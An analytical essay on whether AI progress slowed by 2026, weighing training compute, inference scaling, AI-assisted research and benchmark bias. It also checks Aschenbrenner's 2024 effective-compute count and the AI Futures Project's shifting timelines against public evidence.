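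| Length of run | Training compute | Relative to GPT-5 | Relative to GPT-4.5 | Distance from the 2024 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4x | 1x | 0.8 OOM below |
| 90 days | 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 12x | 3x | 0.3 OOM below |
| 180 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 23x | 6x | on the line |

*GPT 6*, a tracker page on LifeArchitect.ai, estimates that pretraining ran from about January to July 2026, which would fit the last row. The true figure could also be lower, since every total in the table would fall by a third if RL took half of the time at 10% utilisation.

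Even so, Epoch AI was very probably right about GPT-6. The run needed only one to two months to pass GPT-4.5's training compute, and OpenAI calls it the company's largest. If the run lasted 90 days, the compute behind OpenAI's flagship grew about tenfold in the year after GPT-5, compared with only 2.4-fold in the 2.4 years before GPT-5. Brockman said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, so some of it may have done little for Astra's scores.

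No comparable figures seem to be public for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4. Extrapolating from documented models, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, up from one in February 2025. This projection does not show how much compute any one company's model used.

### More compute in training, or more per answer?

Renewed growth in training compute explains Astra's score well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which matches the second case above. Renewed growth explains the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 less well, because the record rose just as fast and nobody announced a run of that size. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in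 training compute. Steady growth in compute could still have supported the underlying trend.

Some of the progress certainly came from inference scaling. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's list are OpenAI's "pro" versions, which spend more compute on each answer. Their advantage over the standard model has grown with each generation since GPT-5.

| Generation | Standard model | Pro version | Difference |
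|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's standard models improved by about 12 points a year. Including the step up to GPT-5.5 Pro raises the rate to 16 or 17, so extra compute per answer accounted for about a quarter of the gain. The intervals around these scores are wide enough that the difference between the two rates is uncertain. The standard models may also have been writing longer answers, in which case extra compute accounted for more than a quarter.

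Inference is a less likely explanation of Astra, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest standard model eight weeks earlier, by 6 points. That is twice the largest pro advantage. Astra is also much better than its predecessors when it can't write out its reasoning, and longer answers can't have produced that gain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% time horizon on tasks answered without a chain of thought at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Before Astra, the same researchers' median forecast was that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is loose because Astra had nearly exhausted their tasks, but even its lower end is ahead of their forecast.

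Running many agents in parallel is another way to use more inference to get results. Noahpinion reports that Naam examined such swarms in a later post and found them less effective than many people believe.

### Better methods and help from AI

There is little evidence that RL became more efficient. No leading developer has published a curve that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's chart for o1. Smaller models have caught up quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced model from July 2026, has the same ECI score as GPT-5.3 Codex, which set the record in February. But OpenAI may have trained Luna on a larger model's answers, so its score isn't clear evidence of more efficient RL.

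There is more evidence that AI has sped up the research, though most of it comes from one company. METR credited AI with most of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, based on the company's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check. Anthropic's best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or 22 points a year. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, close to METR's 1.9. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the second period ends in July with Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5.

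The record across all companies didn't accelerate over the same months. In September 2025 Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record, so part of its acceleration was catching up. A company that is behind can catch up by adopting its rivals' methods and matching their spending, with or without help from AI. OpenAI says Astra is the first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, but it doesn't say how much time this saved.

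The index could also keep rising in a straight line if returns to research spending fell while AI made researchers productive enough to offset the decline. According to Noahpinion, Garicano and Imas also find that each unit of AI progress has cost more research spending than the last. Naam calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That is a reason to doubt runaway progress, but even a contribution too weak to sustain itself could have offset the end of cheap RL scale-ups. Public data can't show whether it did.

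### Do the benchmarks overstate progress?

Benchmark scores could also have stayed on trend while models' general usefulness grew more slowly, since RL favours tasks with checkable answers. Of the four measures that Epoch AI tested in April 2026, the three that sped up with reasoning models all lean heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, didn't speed up. It is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that developers haven't focused their RL on that kind of work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in pace.

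The index's lean towards checkable tasks doesn't explain why the ECI stayed on trend in 2026, because the index already had that lean in 2024 and 2025. It would explain the trend only if developers had trained more narrowly for benchmarks in 2026 than before, which has not been measured directly. The lean is a stronger objection to using the index as a guide to ordinary work, for which OpenAI's nearly flat 80% horizon is more relevant.

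### Ord's forecast for 2027

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord wrote in February that he expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He estimated that RL could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining. He thought developers could then afford another tenfold increase, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the usual compute. When another participant asked whether straight-line progress through 2026 would be evidence of a new way to scale, Ord pointed to these remaining gains. The 2026 results are consistent with his view, but someone who expected no slowdown would have predicted them too.

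He claims that, over the longer run, added compute will drive AI progress about half as strongly as it has since 2020. He expects companies to keep scaling pretraining, RL and inference together, but thinks each is running out of room and that nobody can count on a new method arriving in time. He also thinks the problem is somewhat larger than benchmarks show, for the same reason that WeirdML differs from the other measures.

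*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, argues that even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy, better algorithms will give about 3x a year and better hardware 1.4x. Together they make 4.2x a year, or an OOM every 1.6 years. That is about 0.6 OOMs of effective compute a year, compared with a recent pace of about 1.1, when training compute grew 4.4x a year and algorithms improved 3x. By these figures, progress would slow by nearly half, and it would slow further if better algorithms depend on ever more compute for experiments.

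The dispute then depends on how long companies can keep buying more compute. OpenAI has published charts on which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, and argues that more compute leads to better models, which bring in the revenue to pay for more compute. Ord doubts that compute drives revenue so neatly and thinks revenue more likely determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Either way, compute keeps growing as long as revenue does. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra, four times as many as Astra's run used. If they were all used for a single model within a year, they would add another 0.6 OOM, about the long-run rate.

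*Slowdown After 2028* puts the turning point later than Ord does. It predicts that companies will be unable to sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, and the amount of scaling in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years to repeat.

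## Did the revised counts keep the predicted dates?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Two people have since checked his count against public evidence. Companies bought chips and data centres roughly when he expected, but put less of that compute into single training runs than he had predicted. The AI Futures Project has revised its own forecasts several times. Its dates moved about two years later during 2025. In April 2026 they moved about two years earlier, mostly because AI was completing longer tasks sooner than the forecasters had expected.

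### An audit after one year

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle compared the 2024 count with public data and found it roughly right. For training compute, he projected the same growth of 0.5 OOM a year from GPT-4 and measured how far newer models were from that trend.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Distance from the 2024 line |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 0.4 OOM above |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (speculative) | 0.24 OOM below |
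| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 0.5 OOM below |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.76 OOM below |

Delisle put OpenAI's recent models 0.2 to 0.5 OOM below the line, or five months to a year of growth. The 0.5 OOM shortfall depends on the lower of Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5, and the higher one would put the model on the line. He also suggested that Behemoth's total could be two to six times higher if it included overheads such as communication between chips. But if GPT-4's figure leaves out the same overheads, adding them to both models would raise the whole line and leave Behemoth as far behind as before.

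The audit could not cover OpenAI's reasoning models or Gemini 2.5 Pro because nobody had a usable estimate of their compute. It therefore tested the line on models with known compute, which were no longer reliably the best ones. GPT-5 came out two months later and fell about 0.8 OOM short of the line.

For algorithmic efficiency, Delisle multiplied the savings from better optimisers (the rules for adjusting a model's parameters), designs that use only part of the model for each token, and better training data.

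- cautious: 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6x
- optimistic: 2 × 3 × 1.8 = 10.8x

Delisle spread these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4", which gives 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year, and chose a midpoint of about 0.55. But the audit came 27 months after GPT-4's release, and over that period the same gains come to only 0.25 to 0.46 OOM a year, slightly below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. A commenter also objected that many optimisers promise large savings but few developers adopt them. Without the optimisers, the cautious total is 2.4x. On the other hand, leading companies keep their best methods secret, so a sum of published techniques probably misses some of the progress. Delisle's own range of 0.2 to 0.8 OOM a year is a better summary of this evidence than his midpoint.

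He also checked the industrial growth that Aschenbrenner expected to support the larger models.

| Indicator | Value on the 2024 trend | What Delisle found in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100-class chips | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Yearly AI investment worldwide | about $300 billion | about $320 billion planned by four companies, not all of it for AI |
| AI chips shipped in 2025 | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million expected |
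| AI's share of US electricity | about 3% | 2.3 to 2.9%, including capacity still under construction |
| Largest annualised AI revenue | $10 billion by early 2025 | $13 billion at Microsoft in January 2025 |

The totals were close to the trend, but the largest cluster was behind it by a factor of two or three. That fits OpenAI's heavy use of compute for experiments rather than final training runs. The gap did not close in the following year. Aschenbrenner's trend implied a cluster of about a million H100-class chips in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips were about as fast as 250,000 H100s, which is 0.6 OOM below the trend, though a training run need not use the largest existing cluster.

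Jamie Harris published another evaluation in March 2026, using the AI model Claude to check the essay's main claims against evidence from the web and Google's Gemini to criticise the results in two rounds. He wrote the prompts and chose the framing, but left the analysis to the models. Revenue was rated the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest figure found was $60 billion. At Aschenbrenner's pace of one doubling every six months, $60 billion is only about four and a half months short of $100 billion. Harris softened the wording after a reader pointed out that it was not yet April. The evaluation is useful as a collection of evidence, but its grades depend heavily on how the prompts defined success.

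### Giving unhobbling a yearly rate

Delisle's largest change to the count concerns unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner left out of his total in Situational Awareness. Delisle attributed a rate of half an OOM a year to him and tested it. He estimated that better post-training typically improves results on a task by 2 to 5 times, and that tools and longer reasoning add another 1 to 3 times when they work. After allowing for failures and overlaps, he estimated 0.56 OOM a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9.

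One of Delisle's examples shows how weak the conversion is. RL raised DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME mathematics exam, which he described as a 4.5-fold jump with no extra pretraining. That is a ratio of scores, not of compute, and it depends on the starting score. A model that started at 50% could have improved at most twofold. Measured in odds, R1-Zero improved 13-fold. To express the gain in OOMs, Delisle would have needed a compute-equivalent gain like Epoch AI's.

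RL used compute of its own, though no extra pretraining compute. The amount was small for R1-Zero, but a count that includes the gain from RL and leaves out its compute would miss about half of Grok 4's training compute.

The yearly rate also makes the 2024 count much higher. Aschenbrenner's total of about 1 OOM a year came from compute and algorithms alone. Adding a third driver that grows at the same rate as each of those raises the total to 1.5 OOMs a year, or 7.2 OOMs by the end of 2027 instead of 4.8. But Delisle described the three drivers as adding up to about 1 OOM a year.

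His rates do help to explain the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which the AI Futures Project puts at 4 OOMs of effective compute:

0.4 + 2.4 × (0.55 + 0.56) ≈ 3.1 OOMs

That leaves 0.9 OOM unexplained, compared with 2.4 under the 2024 rates. But Delisle based the unhobbling rate on work published between June 2024 and May 2025, the year reasoning models arrived. Applying it every year until 2027 assumes developers will find a gain of similar size each year. If reasoning models were a one-time gain, the rate will be a poor forecast for later years, even though it fits the past well.

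### How the forecasters' dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough that we can see what changed them. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the median dates, by which each forecaster thought a milestone had a 50% chance of arriving.

The milestones also changed. In April 2025, the project forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that could match a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. Since December 2025, it has forecast an "automated coder", a somewhat easier milestone that only requires replacing a company's programmers. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

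| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030, AGI in 2031 | Kokotajlo had moved from 2027 in February, after a new forecasting argument and the pretraining slowdown. Lifland moved earlier because of the project's model. |
| July–August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 | AGI in 2033 | Lifland corrected errors in the model and took account of evidence that AI could slow programmers down. |
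| November 2025 | AGI in about 2030 | AGI in 2035 | Kokotajlo saw slower progress than in *AI 2027*. Lifland had early results from a new model. |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in 2030 | Automated coder in mid-2032 | The new model gave AI a smaller role in speeding up research and projected slower growth in compute and staff. |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 | Time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. |
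| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue gave similar dates. |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the medians before the April change at late 2029 and early 2032, a few months earlier than the December post did. In April, both forecasters moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half to two years, by either set of figures. The AI Futures Project had published no further update by late November 2026, but after METR's study of Anthropic that month, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher earlier by about three years.

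The year in the title of *AI 2027* is a poor starting point for measuring the delay. In his AXRP interview, Lifland says the scenario matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to a later year would have taken a lot of work. Several newspapers then compared the scenario's year, which was close to the forecasters' most likely year, with their new medians. That comparison exaggerates the delay, because the most likely year usually comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

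Changes in compute accounting explain only part of why the dates moved later in December 2025. With middle settings, the project's old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. Besides the two years from slower input growth and experiment compute, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from AI-assisted research and about one to updated settings. The old model assumed that software progress never gets harder, so AI that doubled research output would double the pace of progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. The listed causes do not include an exchange rate between pretraining, RL and inference.

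The April change came from METR's measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A plain extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, counting a year as 2,004 working hours, shows how much each change matters.

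| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 work-years | 13.7 | 5.5 months | 75 months |
| 1 work-year | 12.1 | 5.5 months | 67 months |
| 1 work-year | 12.1 | 4 months | 48 months |

The shorter doubling time accounts for about two-thirds of the 27 months saved, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. The shorter doubling time is based on data, while the lower requirement is largely a personal judgement about one model. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by less than 27 months, partly because his model also includes speed-ups that shorten both waits.

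By August, the forecasters had started to rely less on time horizons. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

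wait = log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)) × doubling time

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x and a doubling time of five months, which give log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. The date is sensitive to the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them about four times faster, which would move the date up to September 2027. If the present uplift were 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound from METR's study of programmers, the date would be spring 2030.

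Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge they may have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The uplift method is still a useful check, since its simple version needs no estimate of compute.

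### Ord's objection and Lifland's answer

Ord concluded that the shift from pretraining to RL and inference lengthens timelines, because developers can't repeat the cheap RL scale-ups. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also thought those scale-ups probably explained the faster progress since 2024. He expected progress to return towards its long-run rate around then, and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He also said he would shorten his timelines if the benchmark trends held, and he did so in April.

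When a reader put Ord's argument to Lifland, Lifland disputed the role of inference and said he had already allowed for a temporary acceleration. His median doubling time was then 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend of about four. He also gives more weight to simple extrapolation than to detailed reasoning about causes, partly because forecasts that extended trends in computing power have done fairly well. In April, however, he shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, which removed most of the allowance. The data justified a change, but the shorter doubling time leaves his forecast more exposed if the slowdown comes when Ord expects it, in 2027 or later.

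The effect on the dates depends on how much of the pace comes from compute. The table starts from the April 2026 medians and applies a slowdown from January 2027. The middle row uses the 27% cut in pace implied by Whitfill and colleagues' estimates.

| Pace from January 2027 | Kokotajlo's automated coder | Lifland's automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Compute contributes half as much, software unchanged | early 2029 | autumn 2031 |
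| All progress half as fast | January 2030 | January 2034 |

The AI Futures Project already projects slower compute growth, so the lower rows count some of the slowdown twice. Ord's view is still compatible with an automated coder this decade if Kokotajlo is right about how close it is. Ord's view affects Lifland's date more than Kokotajlo's, because more of the remaining progress would happen during the slowdown.

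### Can such a count be wrong?

A forecaster who counts effective compute has to measure how efficient software has become, and software can only be more efficient at reaching some level of performance. The count therefore needs a measure of capability before it can produce a total. Lifland and colleagues now use the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that each OOM of training compute adds a fixed number of points and attribute the remaining rise in the index to software:

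software OOMs = (points gained ÷ points per OOM) − OOMs of training compute

Suppose an OOM is worth 10 points and training compute grows by 0.5 OOM in a year. If the index rises 15 points, software contributed 1 OOM. If it rises 5 points, software contributed nothing, and if it rises 30, software contributed 2.5 OOMs. No result can contradict the formula, because it attributes to software whatever training compute doesn't explain. Economists do something similar when they call the growth that labour and capital don't explain "productivity". This is a sensible way to describe the past, but it can't forecast anything until someone predicts how fast the remainder will grow. Lifland and colleagues call the idea of a single quantity of training compute that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

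Aschenbrenner predicted that algorithms would add 1 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2027. He made no such prediction for unhobbling, so he could credit unhobbling with the unexplained 2.4 OOMs in the step to GPT-5 without contradicting anything he had written. If GPT-5 had disappointed, he could have said that developers had not yet removed enough of the obstacles. Delisle's rate of 0.56 OOM a year is less faithful to the essay, but someone could show it to be wrong.

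A predicted date can prove wrong even when the count behind it can't be tested, but it is hard to refute a median with one outcome. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Almost any arrival date this century is compatible with those numbers. Since August, the project's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a late arrival will not be evidence against the forecasts.

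The model's flexibility adds to the problem. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Project's model has 33 adjustable settings. Changing only the setting that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight settings, which gives a forecaster less room to fit new results but also leaves out more of what might matter.

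Predictions about the years before the milestone are easier to test. The AI Futures Project compares events with *AI 2027* to estimate the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. Its estimate was roughly 65% in April 2026 and 70 to 90% in August, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the forecasters dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute in between. Kokotajlo calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. If the measured pace fell to 40%, he would have to move his dates later or explain why the comparison no longer applied.

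Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction precisely enough to be proved false and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but criticises it for giving no intermediate predictions that people could check.

### Claims the end of 2027 can settle

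In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected models to pass the GPQA science test within a generation or two. The best model score was then about 60%, compared with about 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the experts' score in February 2025, though only with many attempts per question. Aschenbrenner was right about the score, but developers reached it mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which his count left out.

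Four other claims have a deadline at the end of 2027 and could still fail.

| Claim from 2024 | Evidence that would refute it | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows at least 2 OOMs beyond GPT-4 | No run exceeds about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Astra's run probably took 0.2 to 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| A leading laboratory can train a GPT-4-level model in a minute | Such a model still needs much more than 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | Depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right |
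| Agents complete projects that take people weeks | Agents usually fail at tasks of that length | Leading models' 50% horizons were 12 to 16 hours or more early in the year |
| AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher | Leading companies still need people for ordinary research | OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours |

The compute claim looks likely to hold. If OpenAI used the 400,000 GPUs it plans to add for a single run, at the same speed and efficiency as Astra's run, the run would pass 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 80 days. The uncertainty is whether any company will commit that many chips to one model.

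The claim about training GPT-4 in a minute is a stricter test of the whole count because it depends on both compute and algorithms. If GPT-4 took 90 days to train, a cluster 100 times as fast would perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a minute, which is four times GPT-2's training compute and about 1,300 times less than GPT-4's. Algorithms would therefore have to improve by 3.1 OOMs, the top of Aschenbrenner's range. Between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027, they would improve by 3.7 OOMs at 6x a year, which is enough, but by only 2.3 at 3x a year. Researchers could test the claim with small open models, but they would need to agree on what counts as GPT-4-level performance and exclude models that learned from the outputs of larger ones.

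The claim about weeks-long projects will be hard to judge if METR can't build enough long tasks. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have practically given up measuring time horizons because of the cost. Success rates on companies' own projects could replace time horizons if the companies keep publishing those rates.

The claim about the researcher's job is the most important and the least precise. Aschenbrenner set a demanding standard for AGI but called it only plausible by 2027, so he could say that failure was always possible. He also wrote, less cautiously, that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", and it is fairer to hold him to that sentence. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder was more likely to arrive after 2027 than before it, and Aschenbrenner's claim also requires AI to choose experiments and interpret their results.
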